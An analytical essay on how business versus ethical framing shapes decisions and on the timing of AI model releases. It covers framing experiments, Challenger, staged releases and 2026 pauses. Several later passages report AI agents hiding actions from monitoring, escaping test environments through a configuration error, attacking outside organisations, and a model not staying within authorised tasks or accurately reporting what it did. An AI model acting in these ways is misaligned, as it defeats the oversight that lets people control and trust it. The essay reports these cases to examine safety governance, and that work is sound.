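Psychologists say people are using a business frame when they see a choice as a business matter. The frame brings to mind gains, costs and competition rather than duties and effects on other people. A product manager using it to decide how to spend her last $10 million might never think about intruders. If everyone at the meeting shares the frame, they will probably talk about customers, costs and rivals, and a question about hospitals may seem out of place. Even if the separation thesis is false, talking as though it were true can do harm if it makes people overlook the hospital. Researchers can test whether it has this effect by giving people the same choice under different descriptions.

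### How a weak penalty can reduce cooperation

*Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports three studies of what happens when somebody monitors and punishes selfish behaviour. The participants faced social dilemmas, in which each person gains by being selfish at the others' expense, as in the race between two AI developers.

In the first two studies, people cooperated less when penalties were weak than when there were none. The second study suggested that this happened because the penalties led people to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. For example, someone who faces a small fine for polluting may ask whether it is worth the money instead of whether it is right.

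Tenbrunsel and Messick explained this with a two-part model. The penalty first affects what kind of decision people think they are making, and this belief then affects how they decide, including whether they consider the size of the penalty. The third study supported the second part.

Suppose a law fined developers $100,000 for releasing a model before its tests were complete, and an early release earned $20 million. Managers who used to finish the tests out of duty might start to treat the fine as the price of skipping them. A $30 million fine might also make them think about money, but finishing the tests would then be the more profitable choice. So the finding is a reason to avoid only token penalties.

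One of the scenarios concerned possible legislation to limit an industry's toxic gases. Participants could describe their decision as business, ethical, legal, environmental, personal or something else, and 96% chose business or ethical. Those who called it ethical cooperated more. The frame may not have caused the cooperation, because people who care more about others may be more likely both to cooperate and to call the decision ethical. *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002) describes evidence of this difference between people. In one study, people who mostly pursued their own gains tended to judge behaviour by whether it worked, while more cooperative people judged it as good or bad.

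The same problem may affect two figures Tenbrunsel has given for the size of the gap. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Ethics In Business*, she writes that more than 94% of people behaved ethically when they saw a decision through an ethical frame, but only about 44% did when they saw it through a business frame. The passage doesn't name the study or describe the task. If the participants chose their own frames, as they did in the toxic gas scenario, some of the 50-point gap could come from differences between the people rather than the frames. The figures are therefore a poor basis for predicting what would happen if a company described its decisions differently.

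### Comparing business and ethical prompts

*It's Just Business* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann, 2021) dealt with this problem by assigning frames at random. Participants divided an imaginary $87 with another player, who had to accept any offer and knew only that the total was between $5 and $90. Participants also told the other player the total, so they could lie to look generous. Someone who claimed the total was $40 and offered $20 would seem to be sharing equally while keeping $67. The researchers measured lying by how far the stated total fell short of $87.

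The first study had 219 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Most of them first watched one of three commercials from the same company, each about a minute long. One advertised a large tablet screen for productive offices, another showed a woman using technology to help children communicate, and the third showed people using smartphones socially. A fourth group watched no commercial.

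People who saw the office commercial understated the total by $15.25 on average, while those who saw the commercial about children understated it by $5.76. The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to medium effect by psychology's usual conventions. The standard deviation in the office group was $27.54, almost twice the average, so many people probably told the truth while a minority lied heavily.

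In the other two groups, people who watched nothing understated the total by $16.09, and those who saw the smartphone commercial understated it by $19.25. Neither figure differed significantly from the office group's, so although the ethical prompt reduced lying, there was no sign that the business prompt increased it.

Rees and colleagues suggest that most people may think in business terms by default, so watching a business commercial has no further effect. A narrower explanation is that a game about dividing money already feels like business, whatever people watch first. If either explanation is right, an AI company would probably gain little by banning the phrase "business decision" from its meetings, but it might gain more by asking an ethical question.

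The business label mattered more in other experiments. The 2021 paper cites one in which calling a prisoner's dilemma a "business transaction" reduced cooperation, though less so when participants felt empathy for the other player. *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) describes research in which people were less generous in a "Wall Street" game than in a "community" game with identical payoffs. The names may have affected what participants expected from each other as well as how they saw their duties. A person who is willing to share might hold back in the Wall Street game because she expects the other player to be greedy. Managers might likewise expect greed from their rivals when someone calls a launch a business decision. But that gives them no reason to take less care over the hospital, which isn't competing with them.

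### What changes in people's thinking

In their second study, Rees and colleagues measured three ways business and ethical thinking might differ: how far people calculated their own costs and benefits, how much they considered the other player's wishes and interests, and whether they thought abstractly, about why they were making the choice, or concretely, about its details.

The analysis included 179 students at a university in the southern United States. Each student spent a minute describing a picture of a stack of money, the Ten Commandments or a fish, and then played the same game. Compared with the money group, the Ten Commandments group reported about half a point less calculation on a seven-point scale. They also reported over a third of a point more concern for the other player, and more abstract thinking by about the same amount.

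The Ten Commandments group also lied by about $9 less, almost the same difference as in the first study. The evidence is weaker this time because the estimate was uncertain enough that the true difference could have been zero. The money group didn't differ significantly from the fish group in lying or in any of the three ways of thinking, which again suggests that the business prompt did little.

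Calculation and concern for the other player statistically accounted for much of the difference in lying, while abstract thinking was less strongly related to it. But participants answered the questions about their thinking after the game, so someone who had just lied might say she hadn't considered the other player's interests because that fit what she had done, even if that wasn't why she lied.

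Rees and colleagues addressed this in three further experiments on Mechanical Turk, with 137, 151 and 210 participants. Each participant wrote about how to make either a business decision or an ethical one, and completed a few related words, such as "profit" or "virtue". Most then did another task meant to change how they were thinking. The table shows how much each group understated the total on average.

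| Further task | After writing about a business decision | After writing about an ethical decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | $21.89 | $5.45 |
| Compare the costs and benefits to yourself | $16.29 | $22.88 |
| Consider the effect on yourself | $26.15 | $6.42 |
| Consider the effect on yourself and the other player | $12.85 | $10.46 |
| Describe next Monday | $18.75 | $12.05 |
| Describe a Monday two years from now | $7.77 | $14.69 |

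After the business prompt, people who considered the other player lied about half as much. Considering him had no significant effect after the ethical prompt, perhaps because those people were already thinking about him. People who had written about ethics lied four times as much if they then compared their own costs and benefits, but this comparison had no significant effect on people who had written about business. Describing a distant Monday, which tends to make people think more abstractly, reduced lying only after the business prompt.

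Participants in the calculation experiment were asked to consider only the costs and benefits *to themselves*, so the result may not count against weighing the costs and benefits of a launch more broadly. A developer that compares $15 million of delay with $50 million of harm to hospitals is counting other people's losses too. A developer that leaves the hospitals out of its spreadsheet is doing something much closer to what the participants did.

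Each average in the table comes from only about 35 to 50 people. The most important results are the interactions, or differences in how a further task affected the two groups. Their p-values were between 0.01 and 0.04, so if there were no real interactions, chance would produce results this strong 1% to 4% of the time. Results this close to the usual 5% limit, from samples this small, often weaken when other researchers repeat the experiment with more people. After writing a paragraph about ethics, participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted.

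GazeteSU's *Why the Right Kind of Thinking Leads to More Ethical Decisions* describes research in which encouraging people to think about what was morally right consistently led to more ethical judgements, intentions and behaviour. A company could encourage this kind of thinking without first deciding whether calling a choice a "business" decision does any harm.

### Fear of losing, and having to decide quickly

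People at AI companies often worry about losing their lead. In *Bounded Ethicality* (2009), Kern and Chugh studied the effect of describing the same odds as a loss or a gain, though they didn't compare business wording with ethical wording. They told some participants that they had a 25% chance of gaining something and others that they had a 75% chance of losing it. Both groups were trying to get something they didn't yet have.

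In the first experiment, 55 undergraduates imagined trying to buy a competitor's business. They rated how likely they were to hire a consultant to get inside information from the competitor's contacts. Their average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.66 with the loss wording and 3.77 with the gain wording.

The second experiment used 92 part-time MBA students, most of whom had full-time jobs. They negotiated in pairs over a property whose owners wanted it put to tasteful use. The buyer's agent secretly represented a developer of high-rise hotels. Among buyers' agents who read that they might lose their commission, 65% lied about or misrepresented the developer's plans, compared with 33% of those who read that they might gain it.

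In the third experiment, 93 people imagined selling a stereo before a trip and rated how likely they were to invent a rival offer. Half were told to answer as quickly as they could, and the other half to take their time. Among those in a hurry, ratings averaged 5.46 with the loss wording and 3.88 with the gain wording. Among those who took their time, the wording made no significant difference.

This suggests that loss wording affects people's first reactions and that a pause can correct the effect. The pause was only about three seconds, since responses averaged 10.2 seconds in the hurried group and 13.3 seconds in the other. In a separate study, people given no instructions about time answered about as quickly as people under time pressure, so explicitly telling people to slow down may help. But a company that spends weeks on a launch decision already has much more time than that, and a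 manager with a month to think can use it to find better reasons for the date she already wanted.

Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman think that people who behave badly under pressure often don't notice, because another goal takes up so much of their attention that they stop seeing the ethical side of a choice. They call this ethical fading. Before a negotiation, people predict they will follow their principles. During it, they focus on what seems practical, and afterwards they remember behaving better than they did.

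If developers tend to do the same, they have a reason to set their standards early. A company that decides in January which test results would stop a launch doesn't yet know that a rival will release a similar model in June. Its managers can still break the rule in June, but they at least have to notice that they are breaking it.

### The Challenger launch

The best-known example in this literature is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. According to The Dish's summary of Tenbrunsel's account, engineers recommended a postponement the night before, but the managers of the contracting firm, who had been told to make a "management decision", chose to go ahead. The shuttle broke apart soon after take-off, and all seven people aboard died. Tenbrunsel argues that the phrase helped the managers overlook the ethical side of the decision, which was saving lives.

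This was a real decision by experienced people, with lives at stake, rather than a game with imaginary money. It also involved conditions that worry psychologists, including a deadline and a warning that would be costly to heed. It shows that people can go ahead despite a safety warning from their own experts, so a company can't assume that employing people who understand a danger will be enough to prevent it.

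But the case can't show how much the phrase influenced the decision. If someone had called it an ethical decision, the same managers might have postponed the launch, or they might have gone ahead because they sincerely thought the engineers' evidence was too weak. They might also have already wanted to launch and welcomed the phrase because it suited them. And people study Challenger because it ended in disaster. To judge how dangerous the phrase is, we would also need to know how often managers used similar words before launches that went well and before launches they postponed.

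"Management decision" may also have meant that managers, rather than engineers, would make the choice, not that the choice wasn't an ethical one. The managers could have accepted this while knowing that lives were at stake. If the main problem was that they could overrule the engineers so easily, a rule against launching over the engineers' objection would have helped more than a better description of the decision.

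### Ethics staff and competitive pressure at AI companies

Research on AI companies suggests that authority is a problem there too. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) summarises earlier interviews and observations of people in the industry. Metcalf and colleagues found that "ethics owners", the staff responsible for ethics in technology companies, tended to treat responsibility as a process to manage rather than a moral limit on what the company does. Orr and Davis found that AI practitioners felt that more powerful institutions had displaced their own responsibility. These people had thought about ethics, which suggests that ethical concerns had not simply faded from view. But feeling that a decision belongs to someone else can also make it easier to stop worrying about it.

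Neither finding, as Wilfley and colleagues summarise it, is specifically about launch schedules. An ethics owner may have a checklist that every product team completes, but it could either give her a real chance to stop a dangerous launch or just be paperwork. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask what happened the last time she objected to a launch date.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) looks for this kind of influence at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" for cases where a company's formal ethical oversight has little practical effect on its decisions. This differs from ethics washing, where a company uses ethical language mainly to improve its image. A sincere company can still suppress ethics in his sense, for example if its review team has only two days to read the test results or can only give advice.

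Frimpong read company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work. He coded this material for each company's ethical structures, whether those structures had authority over decisions, how much competitive pressure the company faced, whether staff could escalate concerns, and what happened in the end. He reported a pattern only where several independent sources supported it.

He found that all four companies had visible commitments to responsible AI, but that the people in charge of oversight had limited power to change important decisions when pressure was high. He cites Google's dismissals of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and its division of oversight among many departments. He also cites disputes over safety at OpenAI and the departure of prominent safety researchers. He thinks the people overseeing Meta's work often responded to problems after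 a release rather than intervening during development.

This evidence can't establish that competition was the cause. Frimpong chose only companies that faced strong competition and had publicly known controversies, so he couldn't compare them with companies that faced little competition. He acknowledges that he did the coding alone and had no interviews or internal records. Public documents may also miss cases where an ethics team quietly persuaded a company to delay, since journalists are less likely to hear about a successful objection than a resignation.

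Microsoft is the hardest case for Frimpong's argument. He found less visible evidence of conflict there, but still concluded that its well-developed oversight was at risk. He may be right, because staff can be too discouraged to complain. But if both open conflict and the lack of it count as signs of ethics suppression, it isn't clear how a company could show that its oversight works.

Wilfley and colleagues studied language instead of decisions, using 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article with the most uses announced a new chief compliance officer whose former job title at Uber included the word. In 2024, the articles used words for ethics seven times, compared with 687 uses of "safe" or "safety" and 386 of "risk". Ethics was more common in OpenAI's research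 publications, appearing in 31 of 180.

A count of words on a public website doesn't show how people talk in a launch meeting, so we can't infer from it that OpenAI's staff see their choices through a business frame. "Safety" usually means protecting someone, so a manager who asks whether a model is safe is asking at least part of an ethical question. But the word may draw attention away from other parts, such as whether the company had permission to use somebody's writing. Like "ready for release", it can also make a moral judgement sound like a technical one.

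### From the experiments to a launch meeting

The experiments suggest that reminding people of ethics, or of those their choice affects, can change what they do, so it makes sense for an AI company's launch review to ask about the hospital. The experiments didn't measure how often business language has led a company to launch too early.

Laboratory research has some value for this kind of question. Kopelman and colleagues cite a 1999 comparison by Anderson and colleagues that found similar results in laboratory and field studies across several areas of research. But that is evidence about psychology in general, and the $87 game differs from a launch in ways that could matter.

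The participants knew when they were lying, and Rees and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to other kinds of unethical behaviour. The closest equivalent to such a lie at an AI company would be a system card that exaggerates how thoroughly the developer tested its model. But a developer that cuts its tests from six weeks to three may sincerely believe that three are enough, which would be a judgement about risk rather than a lie.

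The money and the other player were also imaginary, so lying harmed nobody. With real stakes, people might be more careful because they could hurt someone, or less careful because they could profit. In an earlier experiment by Tenbrunsel, negotiators with a chance to win $100 misrepresented information more often than those who could win $1, and an AI company employee with valuable shares has much more than $100 at stake.

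Launch decisions also involve groups. Kopelman and colleagues report that people in social dilemmas consistently cooperate more when they can talk to each other. In those experiments, however, participants talk to the people their selfishness would hurt. Managers at a launch meeting talk to other managers, so the discussion might make them more considerate of their colleagues but not of the hospital.

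A company could get better evidence from its own minor launches. It could ask, on a random half of its launch forms, who outside the company might be harmed and what the team has done about it. After a year, it could compare how often each group of teams added a safeguard or changed the launch date, and how many faults appeared after release. If most teams just wrote "nobody" and launched on the original date, the company would know that asking the question was not enough.

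## Release timing: what changes when a launch is brought forward or held back

A company could use launch forms like these to see how its own decisions turned out. Without them, most of the evidence about launch dates comes from news reports, employees' complaints and the companies' replies. To judge that evidence, we need to know what work is done in the weeks before a launch, because an earlier date is more dangerous only if useful work is skipped.

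### What extra time buys, and what it costs

The obvious use of the time is testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has one serious fault, and that each week of testing has a 40% chance of finding it if earlier weeks haven't. Three weeks of testing would find it 78% of the time, and six weeks 95%. But if engineers need two weeks to repair the fault and managers won't move the launch date, a fault found in the last two weeks will still be there at launch. The table shows the chance that the model still has the fault on launch day.

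| Length of testing | Managers keep the launch date | Managers postpone if testers find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 60% | 22% |
| Six weeks | 13% | 5% |

Halving the testing before a launch does far more harm when the launch date can't move. So anyone judging a launch should ask both how long the tests lasted and whether a bad result could have changed the date.

Outside testers need time too, because they have to learn how a system works before they can find its weak points. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production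 safeguards, but they hadn't verified the patches. Verification also takes time, and is easy to skip when a launch is close.

The company also has to finish the system card. If the card comes out a month after launch, a bank may buy the model and connect it to customers' accounts before being able to read about the model's known risks.

Delaying a launch can also give people outside the company time to prepare, for example by repairing software that the model might help someone attack. They can do this only if the company warns them or gives them early access. If it keeps the model and its dangers secret throughout a three-month delay, a hospital that uses the software will be no better prepared when the model is released.

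Delaying a launch can harm users, who have no say in the decision. If the new model gives better medical answers than the old one, people who ask the old one during the delay get worse answers than they could have had. A manager therefore can't assume that holding a model back is the ethical choice.

When a launch is delayed, the developer loses sales and keeps paying for chips and staff. Its loss can be much larger than society's, because some customers will buy a similar model from a rival, which gains those sales. If nobody else sells anything similar, customers go without, and part of their loss never appears in the developer's accounts. The developer's own losses may therefore be a poor guide to how a delay affects everyone else, even when it knows them exactly.

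### GPT-2 and the rush after ChatGPT

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to slow the release of a language model for safety reasons. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Shevlane's doctoral thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on 42 interviews, treats this "staged release" as a break with custom, since AI researchers normally shared their software along with their papers so that others could check it.

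When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the fear was exaggerated, or that people had little reason to misuse the weaker versions already available. Either way, the nine-month delay gave less protection than it might have, because withholding a model helps only until someone else publishes an equivalent. Shevlane argues that staged release depends on coordination, and describes how an undergraduate, and later others, reproduced GPT-2. He also found that researchers who wanted to restrict the sharing of risky models met resistance from their peers.

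Pressure to launch sooner grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. According to Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty*, many observers believed that Google and Meta already had tools at least as good as ChatGPT, but hadn't released them for fear of offence or liability. Large companies remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into making racist statements in 2016. OpenAI was smaller and had less reputation to lose. Google then reportedly declared a "code red" to get its AI projects out faster.

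Google's earlier restraint may have been as commercial as its later hurry. Waiting was the profitable choice while its main worry was embarrassment, but launching became more profitable once it feared losing its search business. The risk to outsiders need not have changed in between, which is a good reason not to rely on a company's caution merely because caution has suited it so far.

Some hurried launches from this period did little lasting harm. In November 2022 Meta released a demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific work, and took it down three days later after scholars complained that it produced unreliable information. A few people may have believed false information from it, but Meta could end most of the harm by taking it offline.

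### Shorter tests and late reports

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date in May. Some employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper that a week had been long enough to complete them.

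He may have been right, and companies can cancel parties. The more serious complaint is that leaders seem to have set the date first and fitted the tests into whatever time was left. That puts the launch in the more dangerous column of the table above, unless the leaders would have postponed it after a bad result. Since they went ahead, outsiders can't tell whether they would have.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, after allowing months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. This is a reasonable answer for tests the company already knows how to run, since a computer can run a model through ten thousand questions overnight. It's less convincing for the work of noticing something odd and inventing a new test for it, which doesn't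 get faster just because the standard tests do.

Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card, its name for a system card, and still hadn't published one on April 9. Google had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for all major new models, and had made similar promises to the G7 and at a summit in Seoul. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming". Google published it later that month. OpenAI had also published its system card for Deep Research weeks after releasing the product.

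Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that companies which miss such basic commitments are "clearly releasing models too quickly". That goes a little beyond the evidence, since a company can test a model thoroughly and still publish its report late, and Google said it had tested thoroughly. But nobody outside the company could check this during the first weeks, when customers were deciding whether to use the model. Google had also broken a promise, which can be wrong even if the model is harmless.

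In July 2025, OpenAI postponed publishing the weights of a new model, which it had planned to do the following week. Altman announced that the company needed more time for safety tests and didn't know how much. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, the company's head of research, who said, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI couldn't later withdraw it from use. OpenAI therefore had to fix any fault before publication to be sure of fixing it in every copy. It published the model, gpt-oss, in August. Because of the delay, the company lost some weeks of attention, and people who wanted the model got it a little later.

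### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of vetted partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company said the model's skill at hacking made a general release too dangerous. Other possible explanations are that Anthropic didn't have enough computing capacity to serve everyone, or that it wanted publicity.

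The danger is at least plausible. CEPS (2026), a research institute in Brussels, notes that AI agents' success rate on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, rose from 5% to 96% in about two years, not counting Mythos. If Mythos was better still, a few months of restricted access could give the partners time to find and repair weaknesses before intruders had a similar tool. CEPS adds that such restraint works only until openly available models catch up. The value of the delay therefore depends on how much the partners repair before then.

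A shortage of chips could explain why there were so few partners, because a very large model needs many chips for each user. It explains the vetting less well, because a company that is merely short of chips can raise its price or keep a waiting list without asking what customers want the model for. In September, Anthropic was still vetting users of Mythos 5.1 while selling Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, to everyone. A chip shortage alone can't account for that difference, though it may have been a bigger constraint when Anthropic first announced Mythos.

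The publicity explanation is hard to rule out, since "too dangerous to sell" is a memorable claim. But Anthropic gave up the money it could have made by selling the model, and an ordinary launch could have brought it plenty of attention. It is quite possible that the danger was real, chips were in short supply, and the marketing staff also welcomed the publicity.

Knowing which explanation is right would still help outsiders predict when the restriction will end. If Anthropic was worried about hacking, it should release the model once defences have improved. If it lacked chips, it will release the model when more arrive, even if defences haven't improved. If it wanted attention, it may release the model when a rival starts getting more attention.

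Anthropic released Fable 5, a close relative of the restricted model, to the public on June 9. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, citing export controls and a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic had no practical way to block only foreign nationals, so it switched the model off for everyone. In *Ship It, Then Apologize* (2026), the information scientist Chirag Shah accepts that the company had taken more care than most by routing risky requests to a weaker model and limiting the riskiest version to vetted users. But he thinks a model shouldn't go straight from being available to a few people to being available to everyone.

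It isn't clear that a slower release would have avoided the order. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the weakness, and that other public models had the same weakness. Shah's stronger argument is that companies will keep launching too early while they get the reward for being first and other people bear most of the harm from a withdrawal. Businesses had built products on Fable 5 within days and had to find a replacement at once. Switching the model off was easy for Anthropic, but those businesses lost a week.

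He would like more stages between a small trial and a general release. For example, a developer might let ten thousand businesses use a model for a month, on the understanding that they shouldn't yet depend on it. This would slow sales, but also limit the number of people who have to rebuild something if the developer withdraws the model.

### OpenAI's deadlines and pauses in 2026

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and other organisations, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures.

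Reporters saw messages in which the employees described their concerns. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but recognises "a need to move faster" on security. He also said it had slowed some of its development. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its account with some care, but not to dismiss it.

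The report doesn't establish that haste caused the attack, though the order of events suggests it. To establish that, we would need to know what monitoring the employees wanted, how long it would have taken to install, and whether it would have caught the agents in time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the newspaper that the company had very bad security and sloppy training practices, but a company can have both without being in a hurry. Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed that their models had escaped from tests, so the cause may not be specific to OpenAI's schedule.

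The executives' answer is still open to criticism, whatever caused the attack. Employees asked whether the tests were safe, and executives replied by talking about when the product was due. They could have said that the existing monitoring was good enough, or that more of it would reduce the risk too little to justify a delay. Employees could have disputed either answer, because both are about risk. As reported, the exchange is the clearest case so far of managers using a release date as a reason not to add a safeguard.

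On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work on new models. The journalist Alex Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources to safety. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, describes a two-week pause in one kind of training. Altman said the company had always intended to act if its models' abilities grew faster than its work on safety. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page report concluding that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards.

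Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* presents this as a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious in public. But a company that pauses isn't necessarily safer, because it may have worse safeguards and more to repair. A better standard comes from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety requirements rather than wait for a fixed period.

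This sensibly ties the length of a delay to the work, but somebody still has to decide when the work is done. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that decision would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is for a company to verify its models' alignment internally. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had already left, and Freedman thought more researchers would have followed if the company hadn't paused. So even this pause may have had a commercial benefit, because a company needs researchers to develop its products.

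OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. More is publicly known about what the company did during this pause than during the previous one. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found flaws that nobody at OpenAI had known about. The company fixed these, barred internet access and resumed training on October 1, about a week after announcing the pause.

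The exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI told Brotli's developers, who released a corrected version. A pause as short as two months can evidently do a lot of good if people use it to look for particular problems, though its benefit would be harder to identify if the company had only waited.

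On September 28, OpenAI said it wouldn't release a new model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised concerns, including about whether the model stayed within its authorised tasks and accurately reported what it had done. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also cautioned that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

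Baronchelli's comparison applies when a fault is already known, and none of the main defenders of separation would want a company to sell a product with a known, dangerous fault. It is harder to settle who should judge whether a product is safe. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, welcomed the decision in the same collection but wanted independent oversight of how companies make it. If OpenAI had decided to launch after seeing the same results, the public would probably never have heard that anyone was worried.

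A company can also keep its date and change what it releases. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes two launches in early September. OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but at first limited its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. It also warned that the model's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic responded to customers' complaints about refusals by adjusting its safeguards to intervene 85% less often in medical and biological questions.

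Both choices affect outsiders at least as much as a few days' difference in the launch date would. Anthropic's change mainly removed a nuisance if most of the blocked questions came from nurses and students, but it also removed a protection if some came from people trying to make a weapon. We can't tell from the percentage alone which requests the safeguards now let through.

### Delays in the EU and UK

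Most of these delays applied everywhere, but companies also hold products back from particular countries. According to an article in Fortune (2025), strict regulation delays products in Europe and leaves users there behind. Its examples are Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which was still unavailable in the EU and UK after its global debut, and products from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares their dates in the EU and UK with those in the United States. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%.

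The researchers then used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, and nine to other factors, such as too little computing capacity, missing language support or an unfinished product. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially on training with personal data. This law affected images, audio and video more than text. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused delays, though its rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period.

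These judgements are uncertain, because a company that isn't ready may prefer to blame a regulator, and the report hasn't been formally peer reviewed. But the release dates are easier to check, and they suggest that Europeans rarely lost access to the best model. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a leading index of capabilities. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked highest, though European developers could use it through Anthropic's programming interface from the start. The Fortune article covers a wider range of products, including video and phone features, so it may still be right about those.

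Delays also became less common over time. The researchers found no case in the first five months of 2026 where a company released a model publicly in the United States but delayed or withheld it in the EU or UK. They now think American national security policy may be a greater obstacle for Europeans than European regulation, partly because of the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable.

A regional delay protects people from some harms much better than from others. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, people in a country where it isn't on sale are mostly safe from it. But someone in Ohio can use a model to attack a hospital in Lyon on the day of the American launch, so a later French launch does little to protect the hospital. The delay may even leave the hospital worse off if its security staff have to wait for a tool the attacker already has.

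### Drugs approved just before a deadline

GovAI's dataset records when companies released their models, but not how much harm each model did. Researchers would need both to find out whether hurried decisions lead to worse products, and they come closer to having both for medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new drugs before companies can sell them, and since 1992 it has worked to deadlines agreed with the industry in return for fees.

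In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline. They reported that 14% of these drugs later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA said the data contained mistakes. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the rates as corrected that July were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, for approvals between 1993 and 2005. A severe problem meant the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind. Carpenter admitted some omissions but said the FDA's records also had errors, and he stood by his conclusion.

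The threefold difference rests on few cases. The corrected percentages work out at about 13 drugs with severe problems in the first group and 11 in the second. Arguments over a handful of warnings therefore mattered a great deal, because if four of the 13 turned out to be mistakes, the first group's rate would fall to about 10%.

The two sides also disagreed about more basic facts. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the FDA said it couldn't replicate the original numbers, and one of its officials said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In Carpenter's corrected figures, only 28% of the drugs were in the deadline group, so the two sides evidently counted differently.

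Even if the difference is real, the deadline may not have caused it. Reviewers might take until the last week to decide on a drug because something about it worries them. Such drugs would have more problems later, however much time the reviewers had. The same could be true of AI models, since a company is more likely to work right up to the deadline on a model it is having trouble with.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, re-examined the question with data from a longer period and tried to allow for differences between the drugs. They again found that decisions clustered before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. They suggested that the deadline cuts short the last stage of a review, when officials decide what the label will warn about and how to manage the remaining risks.

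Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs and that the data contained clear errors. When they corrected both, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an economist at the FDA, had an institution to defend, much as Carpenter had a published finding.

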